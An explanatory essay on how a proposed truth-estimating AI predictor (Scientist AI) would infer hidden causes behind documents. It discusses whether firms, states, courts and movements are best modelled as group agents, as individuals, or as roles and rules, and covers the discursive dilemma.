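# Firms, States and Parties as Agents in Models of Documents and Events

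## How a predictor of documents comes to infer hidden causes

News reports, court records, company filings and histories describe organisations in much the same language they use for people. They say that a firm expects a profit, a government denies a charge, or a party decides to leave a coalition. Philosophers and social scientists have long debated whether such sentences are literally true. Some hold that a firm or a state can be a group agent, roughly an agent in its own right whose aims need not be those of any member. Others treat such sentences as shorthand for what individual people want, or for how offices and rules work.

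Researchers have proposed AI systems that learn from documents by inferring what led someone to write them. Such a system needs some way to explain sentences whose grammatical subject is a company. If the best explanation of a large body of records includes companies with aims, the system will come to represent companies as agents, whether or not its designers considered this. It need not do so if people and procedures explain the records equally well.

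### One sentence and what might lie behind it

Suppose a newspaper prints the sentence "The company said it expects no material loss from the investigation." (In accounting, a loss is material if it is large enough to matter to investors.) Several different situations could have produced this sentence. The people who wrote the statement may know that the investigation is minor, or they may believe it is and be wrong. The chief executive may fear a heavy fine and want to keep markets calm until a loan closes. Or a lawyer may have reused last quarter's wording because the filing had to mention the investigation and nobody saw a reason to change it.

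The company's sentence doesn't state the eventual loss or what the chief executive feared. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that a model infers because it helps explain what the model does observe. The loss is latent when the company makes its statement but will probably come out later, while the chief executive's fears may never come out. A world model is a system's learned account of how the world produces the data it receives, which the system uses to predict new data and explain old data. To handle the company's sentence well, a world model would have to cover how investigations tend to end, how firms draft disclosures, and what pressures the drafters work under.

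Since several explanations fit, the predictor should assign a probability to each. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the record (the prior) by the probability that the record would appear if the hypothesis were true (the likelihood), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The resulting probabilities are the posterior.

How strong a statement is as evidence depends on what one believes about its source. Suppose that 70 per cent of such investigations end in a small loss, and that firms issue this sentence 90 per cent of the time when they face a small loss and 40 per cent of the time when they face a large one. The statement then raises the probability of a small loss from 70 per cent to 0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4), or 84 per cent. But if firms issue the sentence 90 per cent of the time whatever loss they face, the two likelihoods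 cancel and the probability stays at 70 per cent. The sentence is then no evidence about the size of the loss, although it is easier to predict.

The rule works for whole theories as well as for single facts. *Language and Experience* (2025) models learners who combine their own experience of a game with advice from others. The posterior for a theory T, given experience E and advice L, is

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) · P(L | T) · P(T)

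Each theory is a small program containing the rules of the game, and the prior P(T) favours programs with fewer rules. For example, the prior gives any pair of objects only a one-in-four chance of interacting. Evidence shifts the posterior only if it is more likely under some theories than others. Cautious corporate prose is about equally likely under most theories of what the company is doing, so readers can learn little from it.

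### A predictor trained to explain its data

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made a detailed proposal for a system that would infer hidden causes on a very large scale, which they called Scientist AI. They worried that AI systems trained to imitate people, or rewarded for pleasing them, acquire goals that nobody specified. Scientist AI would pursue no goals and would only explain what it observes, including the behaviour of agents. One part, a world model, generates theories of how the observations came about and gives each a posterior probability. The other, an inference machine, answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. The averaging matters most when two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, since a system that settled on a single explanation could be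 confidently wrong.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the idea as part of an argument that training would rarely produce a dangerous system. The main component it describes, the Predictor, estimates probabilities. A second component, the Explainer, suggests hidden causes for the Predictor to consider.

The Predictor estimates the probability that a given statement is true, whereas an ordinary language model estimates which words come next. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an introduction from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. A language model can be excellent at continuing the sentence "The company said it expects..." without having a settled estimate of the company's loss.

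LawZero says it is still building the system described here. The formal paper specifies what the first stage of the pipeline must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

### Turning a source into a communication act

The Predictor works on statements that are either true or false, but a lot of text is neither. "Hello!" makes no claim, and "Red is the best color" is phrased as a claim but expresses a preference. Adding the speaker turns both into statements that are true or false, such as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'".

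Bengio and colleagues make this repair when preparing the data, in a step called epistemic contextualisation, which sorts every record into one of two kinds. A factual observation is a directly measured value, the output of a computation that has actually run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named agent uttered something, along with the source, venue and time. It implies only that the utterance occurred. Records are treated as communication acts by default, so almost everything in a newspaper, court file or annual report would enter the dataset as one.

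The company's sentence would become something like "Newspaper N reported on 3 March that company C said it expects no material loss from the investigation." Strictly applied, the rule gives two layers of attribution, because the newspaper's report that the company made the statement is itself only a claim. Whether the company made the statement and whether the loss will be small are separate latent variables. If the dataset includes the company's own filing, the outer layer is unnecessary.

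In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a contextualised dataset by imagining an internet flooded with text claiming that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on this text would tend to repeat the claim, more so with each added page. In a contextualised dataset, each page is one more fact about the people who make the claim, and the model still has to infer the shape of the Earth from all the evidence together.

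### Proposing causes and giving them probabilities

Inferring causes from effects takes a lot of computation. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, it is easy to estimate how likely grass is to be wet if it has rained, but estimating how likely it is to have rained, given wet grass, means weighing snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other possible cause. There is no obvious limit to the possible causes of a company's statement.

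To shorten the list, the Explainer, a trained generative model, takes a query and samples a small set of latent statements that may bear on it, sometimes with a structure showing which of them depend on which. Asked whether the company will pay more than $100 million over the investigation, it might propose "the loss will be immaterial", "the finance department has a written estimate of the loss" and "the statement repeats the wording of an earlier filing". The first is compulsory because whenever a communication act asserts a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its latent statements. Without this requirement, a system could learn a lot about how companies talk and never estimate whether their claims are true.

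The Explainer has no authority over what is true. The Predictor supplies the probabilities of the proposed statements, and truth values drawn from those probabilities feed into its answer to the original query. The system can repeat this with several sets of proposals and take the average. In outline:

Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) · [Q(y | x, z₁) + … + Q(y | x, z_K)]

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, and each z is one sampled set of latent statements with their truth values. During training, the same machinery corrects the Predictor. If a high probability for "the loss will be immaterial" leads to poor predictions of other records, such as the report of a huge settlement a year later, training lowers that probability.

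The compulsory latent statement covers only the content of the claim. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues mentions the author's intentions as another possible cause of the claim being written, but deliberately leaves such further causes for the system to discover. For a corporate statement, the Explainer is therefore not told whether to propose "the company wants to reassure its lenders", "the finance director wants to reassure the lenders", or neither.

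### Why short descriptions reward causes that explain many records

A theory with enough hidden causes can explain anything, so the system needs a prior that penalizes adding them. In the 2025 proposal, this is a description-length prior, meaning that a theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to state it. In the proposal's example, ten extra bits of instructions insert a goal-directed agent into the theory and cut its prior by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Adding an agent to a world model is thus plainly expected to lower its prior probability substantially.

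They can still be worth the cost. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025), which deals with the automated discovery of equations, sets out the accounting. The total description length of a model m and data D is

L(m, D) = −log p(D | m) − log p(m)

The first term is the length of the data's description once the model is known, and it shrinks as the model's predictions improve. The second term is the length of the model's description. Both lengths are in the same units, so one can trade them against each other directly, and the model with the highest posterior probability is the one with the shortest total.

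Suppose a hidden cause takes 30 bits to state and saves one bit on every record it helps to explain (the figures are again invented). For a single press release, including the cause makes the total description 29 bits longer, which puts the odds against it at about half a billion to one. With 30 records, including it leaves the length unchanged. With 200, it makes the description 170 bits shorter, and a theory without the cause has almost no chance. But the records must carry separate information. A sentence that the lawyers copy from one quarter to the next takes few bits to describe after its first appearance, so a hidden cause saves little by explaining it again.

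Machines can learn to prefer short, accurate explanations. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) describes a neural network that explains pairs of observations by building a short program, step by step, that turns the first into the second. A description-length criterion selects the shortest program that is still accurate, and this choice is used as a training signal. Inferring the causes of corporate filings is far harder, but the same preference applies.

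Bengio and colleagues rely on this preference to argue that the Predictor will learn facts about the world, not merely habits of speech. A single fact, such as a compound having a certain property, can explain what many people wrote in many places and languages, while a theory that treats each utterance as a brute fact has to account for every one separately. The authors call this an assumption with informal support and suggest testing it by inspecting what the Explainer proposes.

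The same argument applies outside chemistry. The statement "The company is determined to keep its banking licence" might help to explain a press release, a settlement offer, the dismissal of a manager and a change of auditor. A statement about the chief executive, or about what the law requires of any bank, might also help to explain them. The predictor gives the most weight to the statement that explains the most in the fewest bits.

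The number of bits in a theory depends on the language used to state it, and the 2025 proposal leaves the choice of language open. A theory that uses the phrase "the company wants" must also specify what a company that wants something will do, and those bits count too, so the shortness of the phrase in English is little evidence that the theory is simple.

The other complication is limited computing power. Bengio and colleagues expect a system with limited resources to use chemistry where the equations of quantum physics take too much computation to solve, and biology where chemistry also takes too much. A firm with forty thousand employees looks like a similar case. A predictor might represent the firm as having aims because this takes less computation than a full account of the employees, even where the full account would in principle predict better. The formal paper allows theories at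 different levels, such as physics and chemistry, to coexist in one causal model, but it leaves the mathematics of abstraction for later.

### When the source is an organisation

By definition, a communication act comes from "a named agent", but the source in Bengio and colleagues' worked example is a document issued by an organisation, with no person named. The example begins "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" and goes on to the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². Fornasiere and colleagues give a similar example, in which an engineering team's report calculated a satellite's trajectory using Newtonian mechanics. They write that if the calculation proved wrong, we would learn something about "the team's reasoning". Both examples are meant to separate a claim from its truth, which doesn't require a view on whether a society or a team can reason. The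 data format only requires a source, which can be an organisation or a person.

The formal paper classes the intentions, thoughts and beliefs of agents, including those of the source, as unobservable. The dataset will never contain a direct observation of one, so the Predictor can at best infer its probability. The prior and the data fix that probability as a definite number, even though nobody can check the intention.

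When an individual speaks, it is at least clear whose intention is in question. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) models communication with one variable for the meaning the speaker intends, another for the context, and a third for the meaning the listener recovers. Communication succeeds to the extent that the recovered meaning matches the intended one. The speaker is harder to identify for the company's sentence. A junior lawyer may have drafted it, the finance department may have struck out a clause, and the board may have approved the filing in a batch with eleven others. Possibly none of these people expected anything about the loss.

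Treating the company as the speaker would supply the missing speaker. This may be correct, or it may be a grammatical habit that the system has learned from its documents. The system can never observe a company's belief, so the choice of hidden causes for an organisation's records has to depend on how well each candidate explains everything that people wrote and did.

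## Three ways to explain what a group does

Suppose a newspaper reports that a central bank has raised interest rates. A group-agent explanation is that the bank wants low inflation and believes that making borrowing more expensive will achieve it. An individual-level explanation is that four of the seven people on the rate-setting committee feared a rise in wages. A role-based explanation is that the committee's procedure ties rates closely to the staff forecast, and the inflation forecast had gone up.

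All three explanations can be true of the same decision. They differ in whether predicting the next decision requires knowing the bank's beliefs and aims, the members' beliefs and aims, or the procedure. A predictor such as Scientist AI would have to choose among these latent variables or combine them, and each one it includes makes its theory longer.

### The group as an agent

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) defines an agent as an entity that meets at least three conditions: it has representational states, which encode how things are; it has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and it can act on its surroundings on the basis of both. The definition, which builds on *Group Agency* (2011) by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, does not require an agent to have a brain.

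In *Two theories of group agency*, Strohmaier (2019) adapts the book's example of a robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. An observer who thinks the robot wants upright cylinders can test the idea by knocking one over. Strohmaier applies the same test to a philosophy department's library team. If the team wants its books in order, a book left on a table should soon be back on its shelf.

Both tests use the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as rational and ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett counted anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system. Physical laws are a better guide to a volcano, and the design stance, which predicts what a thing will do from its design, suits machines. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* gives the example of a driver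 who expects the car to slow down when somebody presses the brake pedal.

According to List, theorists of group agency have argued that firms and other organised collectives pass Dennett's test. But useful prediction is a fairly weak requirement, and a firm's procedures can also help predict what it does. Strohmaier notes that one could require ascriptions of belief and desire to predict better than the other available approaches. This stricter requirement is the relevant one for a predictor that has to choose among hidden causes.

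List's argument that group agents are real uses the higher standard. Its first premise is that we cannot make sense of what certain organised collectives do without ascribing agency to them. Its second premise is that if a property is indispensable for explaining how something behaves, we have provisional grounds to think the thing really has it. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for this kind of reason. Together the premises give us provisional grounds for believing in group agents.

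List supports the first premise by pointing out that economists model firms as rational actors and scholars of international relations model states the same way, as in game-theoretic accounts of the Cold War. A profit-maximising firm may even fit the economists' model of a self-interested agent better than any human being does. These examples are good evidence that the assumption is useful, but weaker evidence that it is indispensable, because that would also require that people and procedures could not explain the same behaviour equally well. List calls the premise partly empirical, and one way to test it would be to compare the rival explanations systematically on the same records.

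The argument covers only some collectives. The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. List also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, even if they share intentions, because the individuals remain the agents. Disagreement among members doesn't disqualify a group. Even a deeply divided party can be an agent if its overall behaviour makes sense only on the assumption that it is one.

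A firm has no brain to hold its beliefs and aims. The philosopher Peter French proposed that they are held by the corporation's internal decision structure, which consists of an organisational chart and rules for making decisions. As Fourie (2026) summarises the idea in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, this structure subordinates and combines the intentions and acts of individuals into a corporate decision. If a warehouse manager sells a company lorry and pockets the money, the manager has acted alone. But if the manager proposes the sale, the finance director approves it and the board votes for it, the company has sold the lorry, even if two directors voted against the sale and the manager privately thought the price too low.

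Fourie considers Manuel Velasquez's objection the strongest sustained one. Velasquez argued that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, and that the corporation only carries out their intentions, though it also shapes them. He later added that only conscious minds literally have intentions, so we can at most speak as if a company had them. This may matter for blame but matters little for prediction, since an as-if intention is as useful as a literal one if it helps a predictor forecast the company's next move. The claim about origins is a more serious challenge, because if members' intentions account for everything the company does, a predictor that knew them would gain nothing by also attributing intentions to the company.

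There is also a risk of counting too many groups as agents. Strohmaier observes that one can roughly predict humanity's effect on the climate by supposing that humanity intends to warm the planet. List and Pettit exclude such cases by requiring that a group agent be rational. Its attitudes must track the facts and be consistent with one another, and its actions must follow from those attitudes. Humanity fails this test because it also closes coal plants, which makes no sense for an agent that intends to raise the temperature. Deborah Tollefsen, another defender of group agents, adds the philosopher Donald Davidson's requirement that an agent produce language others can interpret.

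For a system that learns from documents, the language test is too easy, because any group with a press office passes it. Acting on attitudes is harder to fake, and public records often contain evidence of this, such as a government's announcement of a policy and its budgets for the next five years. Failure is ambiguous, however, because a government that keeps announcing one thing and doing another may have no settled aims, or may have aims it prefers not to announce.

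### Whether outward behaviour is enough

We can ask a committee member, unlike a neuron, what they contributed to a decision. Philosophers disagree about whether such inside knowledge helps make it true that a group believes or intends something.

Interpretivists, among whom Strohmaier counts List, Pettit and Tollefsen, hold that a group has a belief or aim if an ideal observer could predict the group's outward behaviour by ascribing it. On this view, the group's inner workings are at best indirect evidence. Functionalists such as Bryce Huebner and Brian Epstein hold that a group has a belief only if it has a state that plays the causal role of a belief, which can include a role inside the group. Since groups have no physical boundary like a skull, Strohmaier suggests that a member's action counts as the group's outward behaviour only if it engages with something outside the group. For example,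 a team's shelving of books is outward behaviour, but its discussion of how to shelve them is not.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke devised a well-known problem for interpretivism. He imagined a brainless human body that a computer on Mars controls by radio, making it behave like an ordinary person. The intentional stance works perfectly on the body, even though it is only a puppet. A more ordinary case is a subsidiary that carries out decisions made at its parent company's headquarters. Studying the parent is the better way to predict the subsidiary's lawsuits and price changes, even if they look purposeful.

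Strohmaier's own argument concerns two university committees, one for teaching and one for public engagement, that have the same five members because of a random draw. If these five people hide alarm clocks around the department to disrupt lectures, their outward behaviour doesn't show which committee planned the prank. An interpretivist can reply that the guilty committee would own up if asked. So Strohmaier adds a case in which nobody can ask the committees afterwards. Each committee can dissolve itself or the other simply by intending to. At a joint meeting, a coin toss settles whether each committee intends to dissolve itself or the other, and both cease to exist at once. The members know how the coin fell, but no outward behaviour of either committee could reveal it.

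An interpretivist could accept that there is no fact about which committee intended what. Strohmaier finds this hard to believe when five witnesses would give the same account. The example is contrived, but separate companies can have identical boards. A creditor may then need to know which company took on a debt, and the minutes might be the only record that settles it.

Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, defends interpretivism but rejects the idea that the interpreter can treat the group as a black box. On this view, the primary evidence for a group's beliefs and intentions should be the beliefs and intentions of the members who take part in its internal processes. A predictor of documents can use evidence about both the group's outward behavior and its members' attitudes, because its data may include press releases and internal emails. But if Corver is right, it will usually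 have to model the members before it can infer the group's aim. Including that aim is then worthwhile only if it shortens the explanation further.

### The group as individuals

Methodological individualism is the doctrine that social scientists should ultimately explain what happens in society by what individual people do and why. Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, held that only individuals can perform actions that we understand from the actor's point of view, so sociologists should treat a state or a company as the outcome of particular people's acts. In the 1950s the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins distinguished "rock-bottom" explanations, which derive a large-scale event from people's dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations, from "half-way" explanations, which explain one large-scale event by another, such as inflation by full employment.

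Two claims are easy to confuse. The first is that a firm consists only of people, what they do and the things they use. The second is that a complete explanation of what the firm does must cite people's beliefs and aims. Someone can accept the first claim, which is about what exists, and reject the second, which is about explanation. For example, a gas consists entirely of molecules, yet engineers predict how it will behave from its temperature and pressure without following a single molecule. Whether a firm's aims are like the temperature of a gas depends on how well they predict what the firm does.

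Some arguments for individualism are moral and don't bear on prediction. Fourie reports that H. D. Lewis, writing shortly after the Second World War, thought we fail to respect people's dignity if we treat groups, rather than single persons, as acting and bearing responsibility. That may be a good reason to blame officials instead of nations, but it doesn't show that officials' aims are the better predictor of what a nation does.

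An individual-level explanation can also include people's ideas about the group. Weber pointed out that people have ideas of the state and other collectives and act on them. An employee may turn down a contract because "the company doesn't want that kind of business", and this belief affects what happens whether or not it is true. A predictor might therefore need to represent what employees believe the company wants, without treating the company as an agent.

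Individual-level explanations also differ in how they connect the individuals. John Searle imagined people in a park who run to the same shelter because it has started to rain, and then dancers who make the same movements as part of an outdoor ballet. Each person running from the rain would have run whatever the others did, so the group's behaviour is just the sum of individual actions, and one can predict it from each person's aims and circumstances alone. The dancers share an intention to perform the ballet, and each dancer's movements depend on the others'.

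As Fourie notes, Michael Bratman holds that a shared intention consists of individual planning intentions that interlock, and requires no group mind. If two people intend to paint a house together, each intends that they paint it, partly because of the other's intention, and each adjusts their own plans to fit the other's. If one runs out of paint, the other can be expected to share some. Margaret Gilbert argues that people who share an intention have made a joint commitment, which makes them a "plural subject" distinct from each of them. Neither can cancel the commitment alone. A painter who walks off halfway through owes the other an explanation, and the commitment can keep them painting for a while after both have privately lost interest.

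Stoutland (2008) criticizes an individualist bias in accounts where the contents of people's intentions refer to one another but the intentions are ascribed only to members, not to the group. Bratman's account fits this description. Its individualism may be an advantage for a predictor, because the account needs no agents beyond the people already in the theory. Gilbert's plural subject is closer to a group agent, although List would not accept that acting jointly is enough to make one.

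### The group as roles and rules

A train passenger shows a ticket to the inspector without wondering what the inspector wants. The inspector may be bored or secretly think that trains should be free, but the ticket check will go the same way.

In *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue that human social cognition is an interplay of two stances. The mentalistic stance explains unconstrained behaviour by unobservable mental states. The institutional stance interprets interactions through structures of roles, which constrain behaviour through rule-like expectations. They propose that people have a generative grammar for these structures, a limited set of elements and rules from which they can build a model of almost any collective, much as speakers build new sentences. Someone who knows that an organisation has members, a treasurer and an auditor can guess a lot about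 who may do what, and can also invent a new office.

Roles carry expectations and powers as well as duties. Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger, in *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior*, found that mentioning a role such as cashier or mechanic leads readers to expect certain actions and knowledge. A president can sign an executive order and a registrar can marry a couple, but the same motions would have no such effect if someone without the role performed them. Noyes, Keil and Dunham, in *Institutional Actors*, describe such powers as new ways of acting on the world that people acquire with the role.

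The institutional stance is a theory of how people think, and people can be wrong about institutions. A separate question is what institutions are. A definition by Jonathan Turner that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* calls typical begins with "a complex of positions, roles, norms and values". Stotts (2026), in *A Behavioral Theory of Social Institutions*, removes everything mental from the definition. An institution, such as a government or a corporation, consists of behaviour that clusters into roles, together with the people who engage in it, if three conditions hold:

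1. Everyone in a role copies some of the behaviour of past occupants of that role.
2. At least one role has passed from one person to another.
3. All the roles together promote some result, with each depending on others to do so, and other arrangements of roles could have promoted the same result.

A role here is a pattern of doing some things and not others. Professors set assignments and don't submit them, while students do the reverse. If a company promotes people from "Analyst 1" to "Analyst 2" with no change in duties or pay, both titles name the same role. Copying requires only that past behaviour causes present behaviour. Stotts's example is someone who flicks their wrist when making pancakes because their father did, and who may never notice.

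The theory implies that an institution can be announced and widely believed in without existing, which matters to anyone who learns about institutions from documents. Stotts imagines a sports league that announces a new watchdog made up of physicians who will attend every game and stop play when serious injury looks likely. Fans and league officials believe that the physicians are there, but nobody ever sends one. A predictor that treated the announcement as a communication act could still infer that the watchdog doesn't exist from match reports in which play never stops.

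Stotts also replaces an institution's aim with its results, meaning whatever the roles make more likely. In another of her examples, a court system's founders wanted justice and most of its judges and lawyers believe it delivers justice, but it imprisons members of one racialised group at far higher rates than others. The unequal imprisonment is one of the system's results, whatever anyone intends. Someone who predicted prison sentences from the founders' stated aim would get them systematically wrong.

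This theory explains what makes an institution exist and leaves open what best predicts the behavior of the people in it. Stotts expressly maintains that intentions help cause people's behavior. Explaining events by roles requires the further claim that most of those intentions can be left out when explaining a given action. Gab, in *Institutions, Roles, and Agency*, defends the related view that what an institutional group does consists of the contributions of members who act according to their tasks and functions.

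French's decision structure consists of offices and rules too, so he and a defender of role-based explanation could draw the same organisational chart for a company. French takes the chart to show how the company forms intentions, but the defender thinks that once we have the chart and the routines, the company's intentions add nothing to the explanation. They disagree about whether a company pursues its aims in situations that the rules don't cover.

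### What to expect from new people and new circumstances

The differences can be stated as conditional probabilities. Let *a* be what the group does and *c* the circumstances. Let *g* be the group's own beliefs and aims, *m* its members' beliefs and aims, and *r* its roles, rules and routines. In their pure forms, the explanations say:

- Group agent: P(a | c, g, m, r) ≈ P(a | c, g)
- Individuals: P(a | c, g, m, r) ≈ P(a | c, m)
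- Roles and rules: P(a | c, g, m, r) ≈ P(a | c, r)

On a group-agent explanation, someone who knows the circumstances and the group's beliefs and aims could hardly predict its actions better by learning about its members or rules. The other two explanations give members and roles this same predictive importance. On an individual-level explanation, rules still matter, but only because members know them, expect others to follow them and fear the penalties.

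More than one explanation can hold for the same group. For instance, if a company's routines serve its aims perfectly, *g* and *r* predict equally well, and the shorter description is preferred. Telling the explanations apart requires events that change one of these variables but not the others.

| Explanation | New people, same circumstances | Same people, new circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Group agent | The aims persist if the way of making decisions survives | The group finds new means to the same aims, including means that no rule provides |
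| Individuals | Behaviour moves towards what the newcomers want and believe | Each person responds for their own reasons, so the group may split or change direction |
| Roles and rules | Behaviour persists as far as newcomers copy their predecessors | Routines continue even when they no longer serve a purpose, until somebody changes them |

A complete change of personnel is a good test of individual-level explanations, but it does little to distinguish a group agent from a set of roles, because we would expect continuity from either. To tell these apart, we need cases where following the routine and pursuing the aim require different actions. Even then, continuity may only show that the members' views have stayed the same, because organisations often choose newcomers who resemble the people they replace. New circumstances are also often the reason for replacing people, which makes the effects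 of the two hard to separate.

### Five hard cases

A **central bank** is close to a textbook group agent. It has forecasts, an inflation target and the power to set interest rates. It also resembles the robot with its cylinders, in that it tends to raise rates when inflation rises. But a simple rule linking rates to inflation would produce the same pattern, so quiet years provide little evidence that the bank is an agent. The years after the 2008 financial crisis provide better evidence. Several central banks had cut rates almost to zero and could do little more with them, so they turned to buying bonds on a huge scale. We should expect an agent to find a new way to pursue its goal when the usual one stops working, which a routine for setting rates could not do.

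An individualist can answer that particular governors and economists devised the bond purchases, and that others might have done nothing. A change of governor helps to test this. If decisions move towards the views the new governor expressed before taking office, the individuals matter. If the target predicts decisions as well as before, the individuals matter less, but because the target is also a legal rule, a role-based explanation would fit that result too.

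List names collegial courts among his examples of group agents. A court of nine judges issues a single judgment, gives reasons for it and must take its earlier judgments into account. When one judge retires, a group-agent explanation predicts that the court will largely stand by its precedents and try to justify any departure. An individual-level explanation predicts more precisely that five-to-four decisions are at risk if the successor disagrees with the retired judge, while unanimous ones are safe. Roles explain what judges do regardless of their opinions, such as hearing both sides and never prosecuting anyone themselves.

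When a new technology leads to a dispute that no precedent covers, the roles still determine who decides and in what form, but not who wins. If the court is an agent, it should extend the principles of its earlier judgments, whereas if the judges' own views decide the case, the court will split along its usual lines. Most court records concern routine matters, so a role-based model could predict most of them very well and still be useless for the few cases that make the news.

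Financial reporters write that the stock market fears a recession or wants a rate cut. Prices do respond to facts, so one could say that the market has something like representations, but it has no motivations. Each trade has a buyer who hopes the share will rise and a seller who is glad to be rid of it, and the market as a whole is not trying to reach any price. According to *Three Arguments Against Institutional Conscientious Objection, and Why They Are (Metaphysically) Unconvincing*, the intentional stance assumes a group with a unified perspective. That is why a hospital may be an agent while healthcare as such is not. Similarly, the company that runs a stock exchange may be an agent although the market isn't.

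Explaining market prices requires looking at individual traders. If bold investors replace cautious ones, prices change even though the rules stay the same. When bad news arrives, each trader revises their own expectations and guesses how the others will revise theirs. Roles and rules explain the rest. For example, many exchanges suspend trading after a steep fall, regardless of who is selling.

Suppose the banners in a leaderless protest movement call for the repeal of a fuel tax, and the government repeals it. A group agent with that aim would declare victory and stop. An individual-level explanation would instead lead us to expect some protesters to go home and others to call for the president to resign, because the movement has no procedure for deciding what it wants. Nobody would have the authority to say which of them speaks for the movement. The explanation also implies that the demands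 will drift as new people join.

Shared intentions may hold parts of the movement together. If the police close the main square, friends who planned to march together will find another route together, while people who came alone will each weigh the risk. Roles can also form as newcomers copy the volunteer medics, marshals and chant leaders, and these roles can outlast everyone who first held them. By Stotts's conditions, such a movement could become an institution without becoming an agent. A predictor might then forecast the movement's tactics quite well without having a good account of its goals.

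The **one-man company** is hard in the opposite way. It has beliefs, aims and the ability to act, but all of them are the owner's. Once a predictor represents the owner's aims, adding separate aims for the company uses extra bits and saves none. If the owner falls ill or gets divorced, the company may turn down profitable work for reasons unrelated to its business. If the owner sells the company, its prices, customers and ambitions may all change within a month, although its name and registration number stay the same.

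The role of director still matters because it lets the owner do things that a private person cannot, such as sign a contract that binds the company but not the household. The duty to file accounts also passes to whoever buys the company. Suppose the same man owns two companies and moves a van from one to the other. Only the paperwork makes this a sale, because there was no meeting and the owner may never have thought about which company was selling and which was buying. Strohmaier could at least ask five committee members what they had decided.

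## When a group's position cannot be read off its members' views

The beliefs and aims of a one-man company are the owner's. When several people decide together, assigning the group the majority's view on each question can produce a set of positions that no reasonable person could hold together. A predictor may therefore need a separate variable for what the group thinks. It would not need one if the philosopher Anthony Quinton were right that a group's attitudes are just those of all or most of its members. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) quotes his example: to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws is to say that all or most industrial workers are.

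### One bench, two possible rulings

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a court of three judges that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if a valid contract existed and the defendant's conduct breached it. The judges' opinions are as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
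| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Judge 1 thinks the contract was valid but the defendant kept to it. Judge 2 thinks the defendant did what the contract forbade but the contract was void. No judge has made a mistake in logic, yet a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

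If the judges vote directly on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one, but if they vote on each of the two premises and apply the law to the results, the defendant loses. The evidence and the judges' opinions are the same in both cases, so the published ruling depends only on which questions they vote on.

Lawyers know this as the doctrinal paradox. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) call it the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that must give reasons for its decisions, such as a promotions committee or a party drafting a programme.

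Each judge can hold any of four combinations of views on the two premises, so three judges can hold 64 between them. Voting on the premises makes the defendant liable in 16 of these, and voting on the conclusion does so in 10. In the six where the procedures disagree, one judge accepts both premises, another accepts only the contract and the third accepts only the breach. That would be about 9 per cent of cases if all combinations were equally likely. In practice, judges hear the same evidence and tend to agree more often than they would by chance, which should make the dilemma rarer.

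Suppose the court votes on the conclusion and rules that the defendant isn't liable, although a majority of the judges thinks the contract is valid and a majority thinks it was breached. Someone who reads only the ruling could easily infer, wrongly, that most of the judges found no valid contract or that most found no breach. If a case about the same standard contract comes up next year, two of the three judges will again consider it valid, so a predictor that inferred the court's beliefs from the first ruling might well get the second one wrong.

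### What every voting rule has to give up

Majority voting is not the only procedure with this problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure for combining members' judgments can satisfy three conditions and also guarantee that the group's own judgments are rational. The conditions are:

- **Universal domain.** The procedure works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided each member's own judgments are rational.
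- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which members hold which views, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what members think about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

Rational judgments are complete (the group takes a view on every question put to it), consistent (it never accepts both a statement and its negation) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). The theorem covers any group of two or more people who must judge whether each of two separate propositions is true and whether both are.

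The example of the three judges shows why the result holds, even without assuming that the majority wins. Consider the statements "there was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "these are not both true". Each has exactly two supporters. By anonymity only the number of supporters matters, and by systematicity the same number must have the same effect for every statement, so the court has to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the court rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept the opposite of the third, that there was both a valid contract and a breach. It must then accept that there was a valid contract, which it has already rejected.

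Groups do reach coherent positions, so they must be giving something up, and List and Pettit go through the options. A group can hope that discussion brings its members closer together. The majority view is coherent if an odd number of members can be lined up from left to right so that, for each proposition, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents. The majority then agrees with the middle member on every proposition. But discussion is not guaranteed to produce such a line-up. A group can also give up anonymity and let one person, or a few directors, settle its position. This can make the position coherent, but it is then only the view of that person or those directors.

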